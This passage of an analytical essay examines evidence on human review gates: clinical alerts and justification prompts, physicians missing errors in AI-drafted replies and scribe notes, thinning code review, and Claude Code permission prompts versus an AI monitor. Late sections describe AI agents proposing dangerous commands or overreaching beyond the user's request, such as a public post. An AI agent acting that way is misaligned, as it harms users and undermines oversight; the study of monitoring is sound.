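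After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals abandoned the block and kept the pharmacist's call. Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs there, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. A call may interrupt a clinician as much as a block does, but the pharmacist can consider the patient's case before deciding whether to object. Someone in the pharmacist's role for AI drafts would need time to read them.

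### How people get around hard stops

The review of hard stops that Powers and colleagues published in 2018 covers 32 studies. Four of them compared a hard stop with a soft stop directly, and the hard stop did better in three, as TechTarget reports. Only one of the comparisons measured an effect on the delivery of care. In that study, the hard stop saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. (TechTarget's percentages for the review as a whole don't agree with its own counts, so the direct comparisons are safer to rely on.)

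The exception involved orders for restraining a patient, which clinicians have to renew. Both kinds of stop improved renewal compared with no alert, and neither was better than the other. A clinician who has forgotten to renew an order needs only a reminder, so blocking her adds nothing. A block can help more when she wants to do something the hospital doesn't want her to do. Choosing not to read a draft is closer to this second case, but the software can't detect it and so can't block it.

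None of the four comparisons tested whether hard stops led to more adverse events than soft stops, which is a serious gap given why the Pennsylvania trial ended.

Powers and colleagues found reports of unintended consequences in 11 of the 32 studies, including people avoiding the blocked workflow. In one study, a hospital added a hard stop to a note template so that clinicians would have to record the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Clinicians didn't record it any more often, and some said they avoided the template because of the hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected people were entering false data to stay below the alert's threshold.

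A mandatory pain assessment worked no better. Physicians thought it added paperwork without improving their decisions, and many took "the fastest way through the module," even when this left inaccurate and contradictory notes in the chart.

All three gates required clinicians to supply information, so they resemble a review checkbox more than the Pennsylvania block did. Software can require an entry, but it usually can't check whether the entry is true. The false entries may also do harm, because an invented pain score looks real to the next physician, whereas a missing one at least shows that nobody assessed the patient's pain.

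Clinicians might avoid the drafting tool as they avoided the template. If a physician could write her own reply in 4 minutes and read a draft carefully in 1.5 minutes, the draft would save her time only if the gate took less than 2.5 minutes. If she skimmed the draft in 20 seconds, the gate could take up to about 3.7 minutes before writing her own reply was faster. With a 3-minute gate, careful readers would therefore have reason to stop using the tool, while skimmers would still save time with it. Careful readers might also keep using the tool but start skimming, which would be worse. These times are invented, but if a gate requires the same effort from everyone, the tool will stop being worthwhile for careful readers before it does for skimmers.

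Some of the studies in the review found that clinicians accepted hard stops. The researchers credited involving users in the design, revising the stops repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints. In one study, they thought clinicians likely accepted the stop because it seldom appeared. Hospitals could do most of this with a review gate, but they couldn't keep the gate rare if it appeared on every AI draft.

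### Better prescribing, by what measure?

The review by Bell and colleagues found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies of alerts and in 8 of 13 randomized trials. These results seem more favorable to interruptions than those of the NSAID trial. The difference is partly due to what counts as a benefit. The eight successful trials include the Pennsylvania hard stop because it improved prescribing by its own measure, even though the ethics board shut it down.

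Another of the eight tested an interruptive alert meant to stop clinicians from typing discharge prescriptions as free text. Free-text prescriptions appeared in 83 percent of encounters with the alert and 90 percent without it. Clinicians took a median of 31 seconds to act on the alert, so they weren't simply clicking it away. The alert helped, but most encounters still ended with a free-text prescription.

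The studies were also weak. Only 2 of the 13 randomized trials clearly hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants, and only 3 kept clinicians from knowing which group they were in. Of the 56 non-randomized studies, 12 accounted for seasonal changes, which matters for anything prescribed more often in winter. Bell and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

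They argue that interruptive alerts are probably more effective than passive ones, and that only interruptive alerts have support from randomized trials. But no randomized trial in their review tested a passive alert, and all four nonrandomized studies that used only passive alerts found better prescribing. The NSAID trial compared the two kinds directly, but it isn't among the five randomized trials that the review lists as finding no effect. Including it would barely change the count, to 8 of 14, but it is the trial that best matches the question of whether a required click adds anything.

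The type of alert seems to matter more. In studies where Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of one type, alerts based on a patient's laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11, dose-range checks in 6 of 7, and drug-drug interaction alerts in only 5 of 10. This may be because a laboratory result or dose check gives the physician a number she can act on immediately, while an interaction warning often requires her to weigh one risk against another.

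Only eleven studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. One found more surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment, though its researchers said the rate stayed within acceptable limits.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

The best evidence for requiring clinicians to give a reason comes from a trial in which other people could read the reasons. Daniella Meeker and colleagues published this trial of 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles in 2016. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics don't help.

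One of their interventions was called accountable justification. When a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the record system prompted her to explain the decision in her own words. The prompt stated that her explanation would appear in the patient's chart as an "antibiotic justification note," which any colleague who opened the chart could read. If she left the box empty, the note would read "no justification given." She could also cancel the prescription, which left no note.

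The clinician could get past this gate alone, without typing anything, and it was still a soft stop. The main change from the NSAID trial was who would see the answer.

The researchers also tested two other interventions. In one, the software suggested treatments other than antibiotics. In the other, called peer comparison, clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the "top performers," the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months. Every clinician also got some education about the guidelines.

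| Intervention | Antibiotic rate at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that of the control group, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The last column matters most because prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control group. The education and the knowledge that researchers were watching may both have contributed. A practice that introduced the justification without a control group would have attributed the full 18-point fall to it, when it caused only about 7 points. Adding the text box still prevented about one unnecessary prescription for every 14 visits, which is worthwhile for such a small change.

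The effect did not last after the prompt was removed. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports a follow-up covering the 12 months after the researchers ended all the interventions. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among clinicians who had had to justify themselves, while in the control practices it kept falling, from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Inappropriate prescribing also rose in the peer comparison group, from 4.8 to 6.3 percent, but stayed below that of the control group.

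In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that the emails had made careful prescribing part of clinicians' "professional self-image," whereas the justification had relied on prompts in the record. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The fading is less of a problem for a review gate, because a hospital would presumably keep the gate as long as it kept the drafting tool. However, the clinicians had volunteered, and people who sign up for a study of their own prescribing may care more than most about what a colleague would think of it.

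The written reason may well have worked here, after failing with warfarin and painkillers, because others could see it, but the trials differed in other ways too. A physician treating a cold can safely and easily prescribe nothing, whereas a patient taking warfarin may still be in pain that needs treatment. It is also hard to write a convincing reason for treating a cold with an antibiotic, while many reasons for giving a painkiller would satisfy a colleague.

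Skipping the antibiotic, which was the choice the researchers wanted, was also less work than prescribing it, since only clinicians who prescribed had to explain their decision. A hospital can't easily create the same incentive for checking AI drafts. If every physician has to write a justification before sending a draft, those who checked it against the chart type the same sentence as those who didn't, so checking doesn't spare them that step.

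A hospital could require the explanation only when a physician sends a draft that conflicts with the chart. If the draft says twice a day and the chart says once, the physician could either correct the dose, which takes a few seconds, or explain in writing why the draft is right. This would be much closer to what Meeker and colleagues tested. But it depends on software that can find the conflict, and drafts with errors the software can't find would be sent without an explanation.

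Even if a well-designed justification requirement changes what a clinician prescribes, she hasn't necessarily thought harder about the patient. She may have stopped prescribing antibiotics for colds because she reconsidered the evidence, or because she was embarrassed to leave a box empty under her name. The patient is better off either way. But the reason matters much more with a drafted reply, because a physician who writes "reviewed against medication list" only to avoid embarrassment may still miss a doubled dose.

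### A justification chosen from a menu

The blood pressure alert for kidney patients in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* used a weaker form of the idea, since physicians could pick their reason from a list and didn't have to add a comment. They could also avoid giving a reason by clicking a button labeled "remind me next visit." Physicians used it for 182 of the 1,243 alerts, or 14.6 percent, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again at a later visit. The researchers say physicians may have used the button as a workaround, or may have valued the advice but been too busy to act on it.

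The 98 comments are more informative than the menu choices. Some clinicians gave excellent reasons, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once caused the patient dangerous swelling. Others wrote that a specialist was managing the problem. One comment was just "x." In another, a physician asked, in capitals, for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT." Her complaint was reasonable, because the alert appeared when she opened the chart, before she could have spoken to the patient.

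The alert looks like a failure in these logs. Its blood test order was already ticked, but physicians kept it after only 28.2 percent of alerts and signed only 32.5 percent of the orders they kept. About 9 alerts in 100 led directly to a signed test. No physician signed the order for an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.

But the alert was tested in a randomized trial in 15 clinics, and it worked. In the group whose physicians saw the alert, 49.9 percent of patients received care that matched its recommendations, compared with 34.6 percent in the group where it ran silently in the background. Blood pressure also improved significantly more in the group whose physicians saw it. The physicians who chose "will discuss with patient" may often have done so, then ordered the drug in the usual way. The researchers conclude that the physicians had read and understood the recommendation.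 The trial result is much stronger evidence for this than the menu choices are, at least for some physicians.

The trial does not show how much the justification contributed, because it compared the whole alert with no visible alert. The alert also explained the problem, linked to guidelines and offered ready-made orders, and any of these could account for the difference.

The ready-made orders also led to errors. Physicians later canceled eight of the drug orders they had signed, giving "error" as the reason, and in four of those cases the patient had reported the mistake. One patient wrote that a visit summary listed a drug "I have never taken." The physician replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the chart. The researchers link these orders to earlier findings that hard stops can cause errors, since a physician who wants to get on with a visit may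 accept whatever appears on the screen.

An AI draft is also a ready-made answer, and sending it unchanged is usually the quickest way past a review gate. The patient with the unfamiliar drug could compare the summary with the pills he was taking, but a patient may have no reason to question a draft that wrongly tells him to take his tablet twice a day.

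## Do people catch the errors in AI-drafted text they must approve?

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

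Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment. Only 5 of the 20 physicians caught that error.

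A physician could agree with every sentence of generic advice like that and still put the child in danger, because the error was an omission. To catch it, she had to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong, as she would have done without a draft. Omissions also defeated the AI reviewers that Litvak tested. But at least 13 physicians left the misspelled drug name in place too, and that error was visible on the page. (Some of them may have noticed it and thought it harmless.)

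Between 7 and 9 physicians sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. Editing was therefore poor evidence that a physician had caught the error.

Afterward, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error, so at least 14 of those who called the drafts safe had sent one. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

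The sample was small. Only 5 of 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 11 to 47 percent. No real patients were waiting for answers, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and physicians may do worse in an ordinary clinic because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Biro and colleagues had no comparison group without a review step, and none that wrote its own replies. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft.

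### Whose judgment ends up in the reply?

A physician may leave an error in place because she has come to see the case as the draft presents it. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, looked for signs of this at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages from invented cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, until they considered the drafts acceptable to send.

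The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words and the edited versions 160, so the oncologists cut very little. Two physicians who had not written or edited any of the replies sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently. The edited replies did not differ significantly in content from GPT-4's drafts, but they differed clearly from the oncologists' own replies. Compared with those, the drafts were less likely to tell patients to come in or to say what the clinician would do next, and more likely to explain the condition and suggest ways for patients to manage it themselves.

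The oncologists also agreed more on clinical content when they edited the same draft. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.10 when they wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited GPT-4's. This consistency is an improvement only if the draft is right, because two oncologists who edit a draft that understates an emergency may both give the same wrong advice.

The oncologists judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings, and a risk of death in one. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it, which is also where the drafts differed most from the oncologists' own replies. The oncologists presumably corrected most of the dangers they flagged, but these figures don't include any they didn't notice.

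Keeping most of a draft can also be the right decision. Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organization, says 58 percent of the drafts were acceptable without editing. A patient may well prefer a sound 160-word explanation to a 34-word reply from a hurried oncologist. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a draft changes what physicians tell patients, but weaker evidence that it makes the advice worse.

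Heavy editing doesn't guarantee better advice either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed and authorized clinical notes and patient messages, including some written by g-AMIE, a diagnostic AI system. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40 percent of instances. But independent evaluators who compared the edited and unedited versions found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Many of the edits only shortened long notes. If the plans were mostly sound already, the physicians also had little room to improve them.

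### In live use, clinicians turn down most drafts

The physicians in these experiments could not ignore the drafts they received. In ordinary work, clinicians can usually ignore a draft and write their own reply, and most of the time they do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at NYU Langone Health in New York started from the AI draft in 19.4 percent of cases between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the prompts improved, which suggests that the content of the drafts affected whether staff used them.

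A reviewer can turn down a draft without finding an error in it. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the NYU staff tended to choose drafts that were short, readable and informative. A physician with those preferences could reject a correct draft for being wordy and accept a concise one with the wrong dose.

Physicians who reject drafts for reasons unrelated to errors still protect patients from the AI system's errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and that physicians start from 194 of the 1,000, choosing without regard to errors. About 10 of the drafts they use would be faulty, so about 10 errors would reach patients if the physicians caught none. If they started from every draft and caught two thirds of the errors, about 17 would reach patients. This protection will shrink if drafts improve in style and physicians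 use more of them.

Deciding whether to use a draft also takes time. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one. If the draft caused the whole difference, staff saved 24 seconds on about a fifth of the messages. Spending about 6 seconds on each draft they turned down would have cancelled that gain. NYU Tandon reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the savings. The system had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that never received a response.

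A large Dutch academic hospital required a clinician to review every AI-assisted reply before sending it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies that 100 clinicians there sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of replies, but often deleted nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft's text, typically about 86 percent of its words.

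Judging by the hospital's logs, these clinicians had time to read a typical draft in full. They took a median of 53 seconds between last viewing the message and starting the reply when they kept much of the draft, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. The typical draft was 53 words long, which takes about 13 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, less than the 19-second difference. The clinicians then spent another 74 seconds on the reply before sending it.

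Clinicians took 153 seconds in total with a draft and 157 without, so drafts saved them almost no time. People who clicked by reflex would have been much faster. But the times don't show whether anyone compared the draft with the patient's chart, and clinicians may have used drafts for different kinds of questions than the ones they answered from scratch. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that their results imply safe use, but they measured how much text the clinicians changed, not how many errors patients received.

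Clinicians elsewhere have been similarly selective about using AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of which took place in live record systems, all using GPT-4. Average use in those seven was no higher than 20 percent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also describes low use and a nearly universal need for clinicians to edit the drafts before sending them.

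In one of the live pilots, clinicians used 17.5 percent of the drafts. They used 2.6 percent with little or no editing. That figure is apparently a share of all the drafts, so about 15 percent of the drafts they used went out more or less as written. This is much lower than in Biro's experiment, where 35 to 45 percent of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, perhaps because the clinicians in the pilot had already turned down the drafts they liked least.

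In another pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. In examples from that pilot, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but rewrote its substance, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. This may be because physicians who know a patient already have a view of the case, whereas the oncologists in Boston were answering messages from fictional patients.

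Physicians sometimes catch omissions in AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The example comes from an analysis of 146,000 conversations, in which the researchers measured how far AI drafts differ from what clinicians would write, but not how often clinicians approve bad drafts.

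### Notes about a visit the reviewer attended

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. The physician who reviews the note was at the visit, so she can compare the draft with her own memory, as a police officer can with an AI-written report. She therefore relies less on the draft to know what happened than a physician reviewing a drafted message does.

She has plenty to correct in the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors and scored each type of error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if uncorrected. In the table, serious errors are those scored 4 or 5.

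| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts in which it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing that the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Something the AI system made up | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something from the visit that the note got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Biased content | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained a serious error. One told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it. Another said that a patient had diabetes when he didn't. Omissions were the most common problem, but 22 percent of invented details were serious, compared with 11 percent of omissions.

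These rates include only the errors that the physicians noticed in a survey that prompted them to look for each type, so the true rates are probably higher. Memory may also have limited what they found, since they began rating notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and more than 21 hours after it in a quarter of cases.

The scribe's vendor supplied data on how much the physicians edited 960 of the notes. They changed 9 percent of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across physicians.

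Physicians may read a note and leave it unedited because they see nothing to fix, since two thirds of the rated drafts had no errors that the physicians could find. The harm comes when a note contains a serious error and nobody changes it. If unedited notes were as likely as any others to contain a serious error, about 8 notes in 1,000, or some 60 in the pilot, would be both unedited and seriously wrong. The real number could be much lower, because a physician who spots an invented aspirin prescription will normally delete it. But a physician can also fix the formatting of a note and leave the aspirin in, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did with their drafts. Taylor and colleagues did not link their data on edits and errors in a way that would show how many unedited notes contained serious errors.

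*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes and also found differences between clinicians. A small group edited very little, while others edited heavily. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes earlier work by the same team, in which clinicians edited most notes before signing and concentrated on the assessment and plan, which states what is wrong and what to do about it. Some clinicians used the AI system only for the sections they considered reliable. That seems a sensible way to use limited attention if they judge correctly which sections are reliable.

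Carefully reviewing a whole note takes time. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a physician with 20 visits a day would spend 90 minutes editing.

Surveys suggest that many clinicians don't check everything. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, and 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their notes. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of that last group may simply have had better drafts, and about half of all the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

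Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked more directly about checking. At a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, 56 staff used AI tools at least weekly for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked an average of 70 percent of the drafts line by line, which is probably too high, since people tend to overstate their diligence. Nearly two thirds of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Staff who trusted the tools more reported checking a smaller share of drafts (a correlation of −0.31), which is consistent with automation bias. But checking less may also keep trust high, because staff who rarely check find fewer errors.

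The best before-and-after comparison in these sources, cited in *For the record*, covers an older technology, speech-recognition software. Human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This is the most encouraging result for human review here, but it may not carry over well to text drafted by language models. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a drug invented by a language model, such as aspirin, fits the sentence. The reviewers may also have included people other than the physician who signed the note.

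Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should keep tracking errors after a clinician signs the note. Other clinicians copy from signed notes, staff use them for billing codes, and other AI tools summarize them. If a signed note wrongly lists diabetes, the next physician may take the diagnosis as fact. She would have less reason to question it than the physician who reviewed the draft, and she wasn't at the visit.

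### What happens when code outgrows its reviewers

Software companies had an approval step for code long before they had AI systems. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reads and approves it before it is added to the main code. AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes waiting for approval.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests, and AI tools were writing around 90 percent of them. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

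The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The table converts these percentages into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the order.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | about 211 |
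| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |

The reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for close reading and clicked "approve" on the rest, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no problems.

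The reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient toward AI-written code. After the order, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. At the company in He's study, the number of rounds was about the same for both. The greater problem was the volume, which would have stretched the reviewers no matter who wrote the code.

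Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. It even fell slightly. Someone could reasonably conclude that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. But the revert rate depends on several things at once, as the terms from the cost model help to show. Let e be the share of submitted changes that are faulty, d the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the chance that the team reverts a faulty change once it is in the code. Then

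share reverted = e × (1 − d) × r

A team's revert rate can stay the same while its review gets much worse. Suppose that 10 percent of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 60 percent of those, and the team reverts half of the faulty changes they miss. The revert rate is 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 percent. If better AI tools then halve the share of faulty changes to 5 percent, but overworked reviewers catch only 20 percent of them, the revert rate is still 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 percent.

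If reviewing had worsened that much while the code stayed as faulty as before, the revert rate would have doubled to 4 percent instead of staying flat, unless the team had also become less likely to revert faulty changes. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that, in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

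Neither measure would count a fault that nobody had noticed yet, such as a security hole. Developers also often repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it, so r may be low. Because a revert comes after the change it undoes, rapid growth in new changes temporarily lowers the share of reverts even if quality stays the same.

The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers also rose, from about 19 percent at the start of the period to 84 percent by the end. If the code did stay equally good, the automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. Steady quality would then be good for the company but weak evidence of how well people review.

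Hospitals have no measure for drafted messages that is closely equivalent to the revert rate. A physician can send a correction, but only if someone notices the error.

### What does the requirement itself add?

These studies show how people review when their approval is part of the process, but not how much of the reviewing happens because it is required. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar people the same drafts with and without the requirement, and none of the studies did.

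The answer also depends on what would replace the gate. If software would otherwise send drafts automatically, every error a physician catches counts as a benefit of human review. If the physician would otherwise see the same screen with a Send button but no checkbox, they would still have to open the draft and decide to send it, so the checkbox's only benefit is whatever extra checking it causes. The Dutch hospital's rule combines the two, because its software could not send a draft without a clinician, and the clinician had an explicit duty to review it.

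In Biro's experiment, physicians whose task was to review drafts caught about a third of the faulty ones. Even if they would have caught none without being told to review, the instruction can't have added more than about 33 percentage points for these physicians and these errors. It probably added less, since some of them would surely have read the drafts anyway.

The Romanian survey gives some indication of how much people check drafts when they don't have to confirm a review. Nine in ten of the regular users surveyed relied on ChatGPT, which doesn't require clinicians to confirm that they have checked a letter before copying it into a patient's record. The users still said they read most drafts line by line. Their professional responsibility for the document may have been reason enough. But these are self-reports, and no one has asked the same questions of similar staff who have to tick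 a box.

The software company came closest to changing the requirement when, late in the study, it began allowing some pull requests with only AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues can't use this to measure what human approval had contributed, because the volume of code, the AI tools and the automated reviewers were also changing. The company may also have chosen its safest pull requests for automatic approval, and these would have caused few problems however they were reviewed.

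A hospital could run a cleaner test by removing the checkbox for a random half of its physicians, leaving the Send button unchanged, and planting the same errors in both groups' drafts. If physicians caught a third of the errors without the checkbox, the hospital would need roughly 370 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points with it. It would need more if some physicians were consistently better than others at catching errors. Biro's experiment had 80 in total, counting each faulty draft once for each physician.

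## Do people read what an AI agent asks them to approve?

The physicians in Biro's experiment had to find errors in paragraphs of plausible text, but an AI agent's request for approval is often a single line that takes a few seconds to read.

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, proposes a command, and waits. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell the software not to ask again about similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an agent in Manual mode waits for approval like this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

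These permission prompts are soft stops. Like review checkboxes, they appear whether or not anything is wrong. But refusing is as easy as approving, and the command runs as soon as the developer approves it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

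Only 143 of the testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports both totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

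| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands if both had reviewed every one, only 6 more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where the check failed, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming.

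Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is only slightly above the 3 percent of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use, even though most ordinary prompts are probably harmless.

Habituation would produce this decline, but there may be another reason for it. A tester who approves everything quickly will get through more prompts than one who reads them all. Unless Anthropic placed the dangerous commands at random, the testers who met one after 50 prompts may have been the careless ones from the start.

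### Would they have been more careful with their own files?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. A command that would wipe out a month of someone's real work does no harm in a test environment, so some testers may have understood the command and approved it anyway. In the banking experiment described earlier, using real passwords halved the share of participants who ignored every sign of danger. If real stakes also halved the share of testers who approved the command, about 43 percent would still have approved it.

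The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Being observed could have made them more careful, or more eager to finish the task. The result is more realistic because they didn't know the purpose; developers don't normally expect a trap either.

Every session also contained a dangerous command, and developers probably encounter them less often in ordinary work. Given the low-prevalence effect, this may have led the study to overestimate how well people catch them.

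Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode when it published the study, in the announcement that the mode would replace permission prompts as the default for most of its plans. It also chose the commands. That choice matters more for the check's 89 percent than for the testers' 13.6 percent, since a company can easily pick dangers of the kind its own check looks for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

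Developers at work may therefore not refuse dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6 percent. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve about 59 percent of them.

People can do much better than this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of these, although they spent only about eight seconds on each prompt.

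Yan's prompts were few and in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and the participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have put them on alert. Some of the overreach was also a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travelers would welcome, while only 7 approved the public post. They evidently read the requests well enough to tell them apart.

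### Why do users reject plans but not commands?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage figures. An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93 percent. Careful users could produce rates this high if the agent rarely proposes anything bad.

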